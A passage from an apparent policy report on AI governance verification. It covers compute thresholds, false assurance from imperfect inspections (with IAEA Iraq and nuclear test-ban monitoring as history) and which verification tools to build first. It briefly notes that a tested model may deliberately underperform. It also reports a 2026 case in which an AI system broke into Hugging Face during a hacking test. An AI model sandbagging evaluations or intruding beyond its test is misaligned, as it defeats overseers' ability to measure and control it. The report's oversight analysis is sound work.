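*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who has criticised fixed compute thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Pistillo and colleagues accept much of her reasoning, including that compute doesn't track every risk and that better algorithms could sharply reduce the amount a dangerous model needs. They still defend thresholds because compute is essential to training, and regulators can quantify it, estimate it in advance and verify it afterwards. They argue that no other measure has all these properties. They want every threshold to come with a way to update it. They also suggest that, even without a threshold, a court could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen harm.

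Heim and Koessler compare FLOP with the alternatives. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but there is little historical data to base them on. Tests of a model's abilities measure risk more closely than FLOP does, but a company can run them only during or after training, it can choose favourable tests, and the model may deliberately underperform. A pass also can't prove that a dangerous ability is absent. Both methods are worse than FLOP for deciding in advance whom to regulate.

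The defence is convincing for a filter like the EU's. If a harmless AI model is above the threshold, the company does some unnecessary testing and can ask for an exemption. In the model of building early, that keeps the loss L from a poor fit fairly small. The defence is weaker for dangerous AI models below the threshold, because the filter excludes them before anyone examines them. The Commission can still designate such a model, but it has to learn about it some other way.

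The argument that FLOP is only a first filter doesn't apply to a treaty ban, where the threshold is the rule itself and no later test corrects a mistake. The arguments that compute is measurable and verifiable still apply, and they are strong ones between rivals.

### What could replace or supplement the count

One way to avoid constant revision is to tie the threshold to the largest run so far, for example at a tenth of its size. Heim and Koessler discuss this option and say regulators would still need the power to adjust the result. A relative threshold keeps the number of covered companies manageable but lets increasingly dangerous models through. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold, the strongest model below the threshold improves each year as much as it would from a twelvefold increase in compute with unchanged methods,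 or a 144-fold increase over two years.

Effective compute instead corrects for efficiency by multiplying the FLOP in a run by the gain in efficiency over a reference model. A run of 4 × 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient therefore counts as 1.2 × 10^25 and crosses the EU's threshold. Heim and Koessler currently advise against using effective compute in regulation, because the result depends on which performance test is used and because checking it could reveal a company's trade secrets. Protecting secrets during checks would be especially hard between rivals in a treaty.

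Adding other criteria to a FLOP threshold is more practical. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thresholds as compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure, and a threshold can use more than one measure. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and training models more efficiently doesn't reduce revenue. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with ability tests to identify the most capable models, and with the number of users to identify the most widely used. These combinations suit national laws better than treaties, because a secret military model might have no customers or revenue.

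For a treaty, limits on hardware are a more promising supplement. MIRI's draft requires monitoring for any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The memory limit is meant to make it harder to train a model across many small sites. It also restricts inference, because a model has to fit into memory to run efficiently. But Barnett puts the largest open models at around 1,000 gigabytes, so one of them could still run unmonitored. Monitoring inference itself would mean either detecting forbidden work or checking that chips run only approved models, which comes close to classifying compute by its use.

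*Beyond Training* would keep the FLOP count as an early screen and develop separate rules for what happens after training. MIRI's draft offers a way to check whether the screen still works. Its technical body would see the code and data for every run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and could examine the finished models. If models in that range became noticeably stronger, the body would know the limits needed lowering. This check works only while the improvements appear in runs that developers must report, so inspectors would also have to sample some runs below 10^22 FLOP.

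## False assurance: when passing the check means less than it seems

An inspector can correctly apply an outdated FLOP limit and report that nobody broke it. A government that concludes from the report that nothing dangerous is happening has false assurance, meaning more confidence in compliance or safety than the checks justify. False assurance depends on what a government believes about its tools as well as on how good they are. A government that knows its sensor misses half of all violations, and plans for that, isn't misled, but one with a much better sensor is misled if it thinks the sensor misses nothing.

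A check can give false assurance in three ways. It may miss violations, because a device fails or because they happen somewhere nobody inspects. It may measure the wrong thing, so that everyone obeys the rule while the danger grows. Or the evidence may be sound, but nobody acts on it.

The American strategist Fred Iklé wrote about the failure to act on violations when most of the arms control debate was about detection. The central claim of his *After Detection* (1961) is that "detecting violations is not enough" (quoted in the Foreign Service Journal, 2009), because the political and military consequences determine whether the violator gains. His *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) discussed what those consequences might be. World opinion might turn against the violator, or the injured country might react politically, take military steps to restore the position it would have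 had without the agreement, or go further than that. If the violator doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh its gains, the risk of detection won't deter it.

A government that discovers cheating on an AI treaty could be slow to regain its earlier position. If it stops its largest training runs for two years and then learns that its rival did not, withdrawing from the treaty would not recover the lost time. People who trust the treaty because inspectors would notice cheating are also assuming that other countries would respond, and they may not. Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and *Iraq Disarmed*, a book about the country's later disarmament, describes it as bizarre in retrospect that the international community did not protest or even respond.

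### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating seriously, and that its checks never raise a false alarm. If q is that starting chance and d is the share of cheating that the checks catch, then

chance of cheating after a clean report = q(1 − d) ÷ [q(1 − d) + (1 − q)]

If the chance of cheating is 20% before any checks, and the checks catch 90% of cheating, a clean report lowers that chance to 0.02 ÷ 0.82, or about 2.4%. If the checks catch only 40%, a clean report lowers it to 0.12 ÷ 0.92, or about 13%. A government that believes the 90% figure when the true one is 40% underestimates the chance of cheating by a factor of more than five.

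A verification tool can give false assurance without breaking. Engineers may have correctly measured a 90% detection rate in trials, but the rate falls if cheating then moves to places the tool doesn't monitor. Clean reports give almost no warning of this drop. If cheating occurs in 20% of the cases checked and there are no false alarms, a tool that catches 90% of it would produce a clean report 82% of the time, and one that catches 40% would do so 92% of the time.

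False assurance does harm when it changes the government's behaviour. Suppose a precaution, such as a dedicated intelligence effort or stronger defences, costs 5 units and fully prevents a loss of 50 if the rival cheats. The precaution is worth buying if the chance of cheating is above 10%. Without checks the chance is 20%, so the government buys it. With checks that it believes catch 90% of cheating, the government keeps the precaution after an alarm and drops it after a clean report.

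| Share of cheating the checks really catch | Chance of cheating after a clean report | Average cost to a government that then drops the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% | 1.9 |
| 56% | 10% | 5.0 |
| 40% | 13% | 6.4 |
| 0% | 20% | 10.0 |

The checks save money if they work as well as the government believes, but they cost more than having no checks if the catch rate is below about 56%. A government that knew the true rate was 40% would keep the precaution and pay 5, so it would lose only what it paid for the checks. The extra 1.4 units come entirely from the government's mistaken belief about the catch rate. In the model of building early, L, the loss from relying on tools that don't fit, mostly represents this kind of loss.

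Precautions are also hard to bring back. A leader who has told voters that the treaty is keeping them safe has a reason not to look closely at whether it is, and the staff who ran the old intelligence effort will have moved to other jobs.

### Iraq before 1991

The best historical case is Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons, so it had to declare its nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect it. IAEA Bulletin (1999) compares the agency's method to financial accounting. Operators kept records of their nuclear material, and inspectors checked the records by counting and measuring the material, using seals and cameras to detect tampering between visits. These checks tested whether a state's declaration was correct, but the system "tacitly assumed" that it was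 also complete.

Inspectors went twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre. Thorne, who led one of the inspections after the war, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that they saw two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together took up little more than a quarter of the site. Dimitri Perricos, who led the first postwar inspection, recalled that his team found a whole area of Tuwaitha where safeguards inspectors had never been (quoted by the Washington Institute). Iraq had done most of its secret development work there. According to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory, some of the secret work took place in buildings next to the inspected ones.

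Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that in September 1990, the month after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they had begun a crash programme to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that the IAEA was supposed to be safeguarding (UN Security Council, 1995). In November the IAEA inspected Iraq again and announced that it could account for all material under safeguards. Douglas Hogg, a British Foreign Office minister, told Parliament this on 4 December (Hansard, 1990). A week later an MP asked whether he would seek a report on how reliable the inspection had been. "No", Hogg replied, "we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990).

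The inspectors' statement about the declared material may well have been correct, but it did not cover Iraq's plans for that material or the rest of the programme. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers in Iraq. The first team, in May 1991, soon located most of the safeguarded material, some of it buried in farmland where Iraqi staff had moved it during the bombing. It also found buildings stripped of equipment and signs of burned records. At Tarmiya, which Iraq said made transformers, the electricity supply was far larger than a transformer factory would need.

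The inspectors set out to find centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it, but Iraq's largest effort used giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the 1940s and some commentators called obsolete. The second team photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment out of a military camp. On 7 July Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported.

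Inspectors still took years to establish the rest. In *Timeline Iraq* (2004), Baute, who ran the IAEA's Iraq office, recalls that the Security Council expected the work to take days or months. Iraq disclosed details of its attempt to recover uranium from reactor fuel only in August 1995, when the official who had supervised its weapons programmes left the country. Inspectors with almost unlimited access had missed part of the programme for four years. Baute blames the earlier failure on "the whole community", which had not accepted that a useful system must look for undeclared work.

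The detection failure is well documented, but there is less evidence of how much harm the false assurance did. Hogg's answer shows one government declining to ask further questions. But the coalition's aircraft hit every important building at Tuwaitha a few weeks later, so its military planners were not relying on the IAEA's statement. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, governments might have trusted the inspections for longer, though nobody can tell how much longer.

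In November 1991 Hogg told Parliament that the IAEA's reports had shown no significant diversion of safeguarded material, but that Iraq had circumvented the safeguards (Hansard (1991)). *Lessons from post-war Iraq for the international full-scope safeguards regime*, an article in Arms Control Today, describes public confidence in the whole non-proliferation regime as severely shaken afterwards, including in the parts that had worked.

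The failure of inspections in the 1980s may have hurt their credibility in 2003. On 7 March of that year, after 247 inspections at 147 sites, the IAEA's director general reported no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The American-led search after the invasion found nothing to contradict him. Baute, defending his own office, complains that policymakers had paid more attention to alarming claims on television than to technical reports, and that critics still cited the failure of the 1980s as proof that inspections don't work. Once a verification system has given false assurance, governments may be less likely to believe it even when its evidence is good. For AI, that distrust would add to the anxiety about China that Qian found in Washington.

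### The Additional Protocol of 1997

The IAEA spent about five years reviewing its methods, and in May 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement to each state's existing agreement. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, also from Brookhaven, explains that the protocol made it an explicit goal to provide assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

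States that accept the protocol must describe their whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to waste, along with related research and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit any building on a nuclear site at short notice and take environmental samples in more places, to look for the tiny particles that nuclear work leaves behind. Analysts then compare the declaration with satellite images, trade data and other outside information, looking for equipment, infrastructure or traces that don't match it.

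It is debatable how much of the original failure could only be fixed with a new treaty text. The old agreements already applied to all nuclear material in a country and allowed special inspections if the IAEA suspected that a state was withholding information. The IAEA also began some reforms, such as earlier reporting of building designs, under its existing powers. The Brookhaven history still places most of the blame on the system itself, which in effect confined inspectors to certain points in declared buildings and gave them little information about anything else.

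The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which extends inspections beyond declared sites, is voluntary. By December 1999, the agency's board had approved 46 of these protocols, but only eight were fully in force. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted 152 signatories in December 2021, of which 138 had implemented it. Iran signed in 2003 but never ratified it. It stopped applying the protocol in 2006 and resumed provisionally ten years later under the nuclear deal. Wider inspections therefore depended on each state's consent, and a state with something to hide has the least reason to agree. An AI treaty that covers only declared sites could have the same problem if inspectors later need wider access.

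### Proving a negative

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack and co-authors at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, discusses the general problem. A state can easily prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but proving that it lacks one is much harder because no single demonstration would be enough. Similarly, a state can show inspectors what one research team is doing but can hardly show that no other team exists.

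They describe three ways inspectors deal with this. Inspectors start from declared sites, because a declaration makes a limited number of testable claims. Inspectors also look for omissions and inconsistencies in the declarations. Where an essential input exists in a known and limited quantity, they can account for as much of it as possible, so that less is left for secret work.

A tool that covers only declared data centres helps directly with the first of these, and contributes to the third by showing how the declared chips were used. Its clean report means only that no forbidden run took place at the listed sites, but a politician could easily repeat this as "no forbidden run took place". The gap between the two statements is as wide as it was at Tuwaitha. Of the six approaches to verification, intelligence work and whistleblowers are the most likely to close it.

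Accounting for chips narrows the gap only if the total count is accurate. Suppose a country has about a million of the illustrative chips used earlier, each achieving 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Roughly 8,000 of them could perform 10^26 FLOP in a year if the operator linked them efficiently. To rule out one secret run of that size, inspectors would therefore have to know the total to within about 0.8%, however well they monitored the declared sites. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to rule out a hidden group of about 80 chips.

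Secret factories could make the total misleading. Harack and his co-authors reply that a country can't use the same money and skilled people for both known and secret chip production, so inspectors could still roughly estimate what might be hidden. This seems a reasonable way to limit the scale of cheating, though it can't rule out a small programme. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many separate data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, large buildings and unusual power demand would be weaker evidence than the electricity supply was at Tarmiya.

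Domestic testing can also give false assurance when companies choose which models to submit. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading AI companies, to test models that the companies volunteer before release. Taylor (2026), who founded the US government's centre for AI testing and now runs a company called Axiomatic AI, objects in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that this puts the measuring inside the institutions being measured. The body could truthfully report that every model it tested had passed, but the public would learn nothing about a model that a company used internally and never submitted.

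### How to limit false assurance

Several independent checks can help. If two checks each catch 40% of cheating, and their failures are unrelated, together they catch 64%, and a clean report from both lowers the chance of cheating from 20% to 8.3%. A third lowers it to about 5%. Additional checks help much less when they all miss the same cheating. If 44% of cheating happens at declared sites, and each check catches 90% of that cheating and none elsewhere, one check catches 40% of all cheating, two catch 44%, and adding more checks of this kind can't raise the total above 44%. A network tap and a power meter on the same building may fail independently, but neither can detect an undeclared building.

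An incident in the summer of 2026 illustrates the value of having observers outside the AI developer. During a test of hacking ability, a system using OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Taylor, Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in five days before OpenAI linked it to the test.

Publishing error rates would directly counter the mistaken belief that passing a check proves more than it does. Taylor wants public evaluations of AI systems to report what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. His proposal is about testing models, but treaty inspectors also most need to report how much remains unmeasured. The IAEA had precise technical criteria for detecting the loss of declared material. An error rate based on those criteria could have been small and accurate, but it would not have covered the 400 tonnes of material that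 Iraq never reported. Inspectors would need to give two figures, one for the sites they see and a much rougher one for the whole country. The IAEA did something like this in the 1990s, when it cautioned that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide.

Publishing weaknesses may help a cheat. Taylor answers that cryptography became trustworthy because its standards are public. But cryptographic methods can be public because their security depends on a secret key, whereas knowing where the gaps in coverage are helps a cheat directly. A government could publish the overall figure and give the details privately to its leaders, because they decide which precautions to drop.

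Adversarial testing, in which a skilled team tries to defeat a tool before anyone relies on it, would give more realistic figures than the developers' own trials. IFP's proposed competition with mock treaties is the most developed plan for testing AI verification tools this way. Its teams would be weaker than a major intelligence service, so the catch rate it measured would be an upper limit on the real one. The competition would also have to let teams hide work outside the declared clusters, or it would repeat the IAEA's assumption that the list of sites was complete.

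A more basic reply is that an imperfect check is still better than none. US Secretary of State George Shultz defended the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles by telling the Senate that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification". MIRI's draft AI treaty also accepts gaps by leaving groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. In the example above, passing even the 40% check lowers the chance of cheating from 20% to 13%. The check also sometimes catches cheating and may deter some of it. If deterrence reduced the starting chance from 20% to 15%, even the overconfident government in the table would lose about 4.8 units on average, slightly less than the 5 it loses with no checks.

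That reply fails when a government drops a precaution that is worth more than the check. It also fails if the check deters only states that don't know its gaps, since a state that knows them would keep cheating and benefit from the clean reports. And it fails in the case that worried Iklé, where a government pays for inspections and accepts limits on itself but has no response ready when the inspectors find something. Parties to an agreement without checks at least know that they can't confirm compliance. States accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without checks, partly because, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to seriously threaten their security. Few governments would say the same about AI, which gives them a good reason to build checks but also makes it more dangerous to overrate them.

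## Nuclear test monitoring: a case of building early

In 1958 scientists from both sides of the Cold War designed a network to detect secret nuclear tests, but governments did not agree on a treaty with such a network until 1996. In between, early work on verification damaged one round of talks and helped prepare for another. Both those who favor building verification tools early and those who favor waiting can therefore cite this history.

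### A network designed from one explosion

By the late 1950s, fallout from open-air tests had created pressure for a ban. Scientists expected to detect such tests easily from sound, radio waves and radioactive debris. A deep underground test releases no debris, so distant observers have only its seismic waves, which are vibrations like those from earthquakes. A complete ban therefore needed a way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

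Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the experts who met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 had data from only one underground nuclear explosion. This was Rainier, which the United States had set off in Nevada the previous September, with a yield of 1.7 kilotons (the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT).

The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, so the first wave should lift the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, the ground at some stations should drop first. A clear drop at a single station would therefore rule out an explosion.

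The size of the network depended on how small an explosion it had to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected this network to identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to check the rest, which the Soviet side estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

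In August, both sides endorsed a system based on Penney's plan, but they disagreed about the purpose of the experts' work. President Eisenhower had called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to carrying out political decisions. Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the Americans thought the experts were finding out whether a treaty was feasible.

### How new data soured the talks

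The United States carried out more underground tests that October, in the Hardtack II series. Richards and Zavales count eight underground explosions, two of which produced enough seismic data to assess the network. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the historian Kai-Henrik Barth counts seven, five of which produced significant seismic waves. The signals were about 60% as strong as American scientists had expected from Rainier, and the first movement of the ground was harder to see.

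The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* covers a meeting at the end of December 1958, two months after formal negotiations had opened. A group of seismologists had concluded that the Geneva experts' claims about 5 kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20 KT". The officials agreed they had to reopen the question. One worried about the American public, who regarded the Geneva report as authoritative.

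Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. When scientists from both sides met again in November 1959, Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, treated the 1958 report as binding. His team objected that the American seismographs did not match the ones described in the report, and the American chairman replied that no existing instrument did.

The two sides also disagreed about which readings to count. The Americans calculated that a one-kiloton explosion would have a seismic magnitude of 3.65, and the Soviets calculated about 4.2. Weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so a monitoring system would have to distinguish the explosion from 25,000 earthquakes a year by the American figure, but only 3,000 by the Soviet one. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality.

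American physicists had meanwhile calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction more likely. Critics complained that the 1958 conference had not discussed deliberate cheating, so the theory looked to the Soviet side like a new obstacle. Fedorov asked whether Albert Latter, one of the physicists behind the theory, had come to help end testing or to prevent that.

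Some of the American revisions were also wrong. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. The 1958 experts had been closer to the truth on this point than their critics, but they could not show it with data from only one explosion.

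An early agreement could have written one of these mistakes into a treaty. In February 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which its experts equated with about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted that threshold in March, but not the inspections that went with it. Seismologists later found that magnitude 4.75 corresponded to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 at the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. The treaty would have let the United States test bombs four times as powerful as the Soviet Union could, and the United States, having the advantage, could have refused to change the threshold.

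### Seven inspections or three

The later talks centred on how many suspicious events inspectors could visit each year. The United States first asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union. By early 1963 it wanted seven, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was offering three. Mark Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, not technical findings.

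The American figure was originally based on a 1960 plan to inspect 30% of unidentified events, which US officials thought would mean about 20 inspections a year. By 1962 better earthquake records had cut the expected number of unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 to between 10 and 15. At the same 30% rate, that would have meant three to five inspections, close to Khrushchev's offer. But by then the United States had also dropped the magnitude threshold, so its proposed treaty covered smaller explosions, which gave it a reason to ask for more inspections.

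The number of inspections was also an incomplete measure of what they could achieve. If there were 12 unexplained events in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose at random, seven inspections would have a 58% chance of including the test and three would have a 25% chance. But if inspectors who went to the right place found proof only 40% of the time, seven inspections would have a 23% chance of exposing the test, slightly less than three inspections that always found proof.

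How thorough inspections would be depended on rules that the two sides had not settled, such as how large an area inspectors could search. An American test in December 1961 showed how much these rules mattered. Gnome, a 3-kiloton explosion in New Mexico, took place about 350 metres underground, but analysts using its seismic signals estimated its depth at about 130 kilometres. Under criteria the Soviet Union had proposed in 1960, inspectors could not investigate anything deeper than 60 kilometres. Even if an inspection had been allowed, the explosion would have been outside the 200 square kilometres that inspectors could search.

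The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963) contains a letter to Khrushchev in which President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, described an impasse. Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily, while they wanted to settle how inspections would work first. They also suggested a quota covering several years. According to *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from that April, the offer was believed to be 30 inspections over seven years, or just over four a year.

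The dispute over numbers therefore delayed the question of what inspections should do, though it did not hide that question. It probably wasn't the only reason the talks failed. Richards and Zavales think the US Senate might have rejected a complete ban even if the two leaders had agreed on a number. The treaty signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and did not mention verification. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

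### What Vela changed

The dispute over the Hardtack data did lead to useful research. In March 1959 a US panel recommended large-scale work in seismology, which became part of a Defense Department programme called Vela. Before 1960 seismology received about $0.7 million a year in national funding. Barth reports that the department raised government funding more than 30-fold.

One result was a worldwide network of about 125 seismograph stations, most of them outside the United States, that all recorded in the same format. Before this, seismologists rarely saw the paper records kept at other institutions. The network recorded earthquakes as well as explosions, and its data supported the theory of plate tectonics.

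Better data soon showed that the method at the centre of the 1958 plan was unreliable, because background noise often makes it impossible to tell whether the ground first moved up or down. In June 1963 a team of seismologists published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes produced surface waves, which spread along the ground, 5 to 10 times stronger than those from any explosion of otherwise similar size. Comparing surface waves with the waves that travel through the Earth's interior became the standard way to tell explosions from earthquakes.

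The paper came out less than two months before negotiators finished the 1963 treaty, too late to affect it. A Western draft from August 1962 had relied on first motion or depth to show that an event was an earthquake. If governments had adopted that draft, they would have written a failing method into a treaty just before a better one appeared.

The 1958 network would still have been worth building. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the level of monitoring the United States wanted in 1963, and that the full 1958 network would have been about ten times as sensitive as that level required. Seismologists could have applied the new method to the stations' data once someone discovered it. In the model of building early, the network was a good fit even though the first method for interpreting its data was not.

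Vela also tested the theory that a country could cheat by hiding explosions in cavities. Its engineers planned a 100-ton test that they expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that and had not started building the cavity. This made the threat look much less practical, though it didn't prove that the Soviet Union couldn't do it.

Vela was useful even without a treaty because the United States needed to follow other countries' tests anyway. Not all of its work was open. For example, a 1971 study supporting the surface-wave method at lower magnitudes was not released for several years.

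### Twenty years of rehearsal

In 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, were convinced after an expert meeting in Geneva that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. *The GSE Story* (Rodolfo Console, 2025) describes how Sweden and other countries took up their idea of a permanent group. The Geneva disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) on 22 July 1976, with members from NATO, the Warsaw Pact and neutral countries. Console was a member. The group had to specify which stations a global system would use, how they would send data and what the data centres would do.

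Governments briefly returned to the idea of a complete ban in the late 1970s, but full negotiations did not begin until January 1994. The group ran three large trials, the last of which overlapped with those negotiations.

| Trial | What countries exchanged | Who analysed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Short reports of signals, such as arrival times and strengths | Experimental centres in several countries |
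| 1991 | The same reports plus recordings of the signals themselves | Four experimental centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and near Washington |
| January 1995 to February 2000 | Continuous data from main stations, with more from others on request | One prototype centre near Washington |

Thirty-seven countries sent data for the first trial, according to *Planning and Conducting an International Seismic Data Exchange Experiment*, a report on the preparations and results. The experts practised mostly on natural earthquakes, which supplied a constant stream of signals that nobody needed to keep secret.

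The trials also changed the design. In 1987 the group planned for several data centres, but it later moved to one. In the 1991 trial the system handled 3.1 megabytes a day. The present system handles 36 gigabytes a day, more than 11,000 times as much, but still combines shared stations with central analysis of their data.

Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Frode Ringdal (1996), the group's scientific secretary, wrote that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the treaty's four technologies largely because of the group. The other three detect low-frequency sound in the air, sound in the oceans, and radioactive material. The prototype centre passed its work to the treaty organisation in Vienna in February 2000, and its software followed by early 2002.

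The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations, which send data continuously, and 120 auxiliary stations, which send it on request. The whole network has about 300 sensor stations, according to Baker's 2023 review of nuclear agreements. Richards and Zavales put the primary network's detection limit at about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the later formula for Nevada holds for explosions that small, this magnitude corresponds to a yield of about 0.15 kilotons, compared with the 5 kilotons the experts aimed for in 1958.

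In its five years, the prototype centre listed 99,212 events in its reviewed bulletins, or about 53 a day. The Vienna system has since recorded North Korea's nuclear tests. Baker found no known major failure, though an undetected test would not appear in that record. The treaty still isn't in force, because eight of the 44 countries that must ratify it had not done so when Baker wrote. Until it takes effect, the organisation can't send inspectors to a suspicious site.

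### Why some early work helped and some did harm

The 1958 conference lasted about seven weeks and relied on data from one explosion, and its conclusions became the basis for a treaty within months. After that, any correction weakened one government's negotiating position. If American scientists were right about Hardtack, the Soviet Union would have to accept more inspections, so Soviet scientists had reason to dispute the instruments and the statistics. The Group of Scientific Experts had years to correct its mistakes, and a poor trial result did not weaken any government's negotiating position.

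Negotiators in 1958 had to start from a theoretical design, and advocates of building early can point out that those in 1994 did not. The governments that began testing the monitoring system in the 1980s could not have known when negotiations would become possible. Waiting in 1958 would not have solved the problem by itself, because much of what was learned later came from research the dispute had prompted.

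Sceptics can reply that having the monitoring tools ready did not produce a treaty. Seismologists had met the American requirement of 1963 by the late 1960s, yet governments kept testing for another quarter of a century. That supports Panda and McKeon's view that politics was the main obstacle. It is also hard to say how much time the group saved in the 1990s, because nobody knows how the negotiations would have gone without it.

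### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The physics of explosions and earthquakes did not change while scientists learned to tell them apart, so a recording from 1963 could still help to test a method in 1996, and each improvement in the instruments made cheating harder. AI developers, by contrast, keep changing what inspectors have to measure, so power meters and FLOP thresholds can go out of date even if they work well at first.

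Nuclear test negotiators also had a simpler thing to ban. A nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't, and it lasts a fraction of a second. Governments have no similarly clear definition of a dangerous AI system, which makes it harder to test whether a verification tool suits its purpose.

Seismic waves also cross borders, so American scientists could study Soviet tests without Moscow's permission, and Vela could develop for years without an agreement. A data centre's computation sends out no comparable signal, so learning what the chips are doing usually requires the owner's cooperation. Daley warns that access that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets, and that better analysis can increase both the reassurance and the exposure. Countries could practise with earthquake data because it revealed little that was secret, and AI researchers would need test data that is equally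 harmless to share.

Daley also argues that the strategic situation is different for AI. Some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. If a country expects a lasting, decisive lead in AI, it has less reason to accept limits, however good the monitoring.

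## Which tools to build first, and what is left undone

In the 1960s the Vela programme could pay for a seismograph network, new theory and tests of cheating methods all at once. But so few people work on AI verification that building one tool usually means delaying another. Each tool takes money, specialists and political attention away from the others. This diversion of effort is part of c in the model of building early, and it matters most when the first tool turns out to be the wrong one.

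### How much effort there is to divert

Suppose the field has 50 specialists and wants three tools, each of which takes 50 person-years. If everyone works on one tool at a time, the tools are ready after one, two and three years. If the group splits evenly, all three are ready after three years. Working on one tool at a time therefore finishes the first two earlier and the third no later. But if a political opening comes after one year, only one tool will be ready, and it may not be the one governments need. If half the work on each tool is the same, because all of them need network taps and secured servers, the total falls from 150 person-years to 100, and the last tool is ready after two years.

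Fist and colleagues reported about fifty specialists, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, also describes "a small group of engineers". More people are interested. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, over 100 researchers and engineers came to a one-day meeting in May 2026 on how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. The research organisation FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held it alongside a computer security conference, and the topics ranged from confidential computing to analog sensors. Many attendees probably don't work on treaties, so the turnout doesn't show that the field has doubled, but it does suggest that the field can recruit from computer security.

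Most published sums are proposals, such as the tens of millions of dollars that IFP suggested for a shared test cluster, so it is hard to tell how much money one tool takes from the others. The overlap in people is easier to see. Cankaya lists Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project as a participant in the Berkeley workshop, and Dean later co-wrote a plan for auditing companies' use of compute, although the workshop had mostly agreed to start with a different system. One person is weak evidence, but the field is so small that a few people changing projects can stall a tool.

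Early projects can also attract people, especially when someone needs the result now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year to enforce its export controls. The checks cover whether chips are still where they should be, whether buyers are legitimate, and whether anyone uses the chips for a prohibited purpose. Avellar and Grunewald expect that the same mechanisms could help monitor a future international agreement. This work has a government customer even without a treaty, so it can pay for engineers whom treaty work alone could not support. As discussed under lock-in, the drawback is that Beijing may distrust any tool that grows out of American export enforcement.

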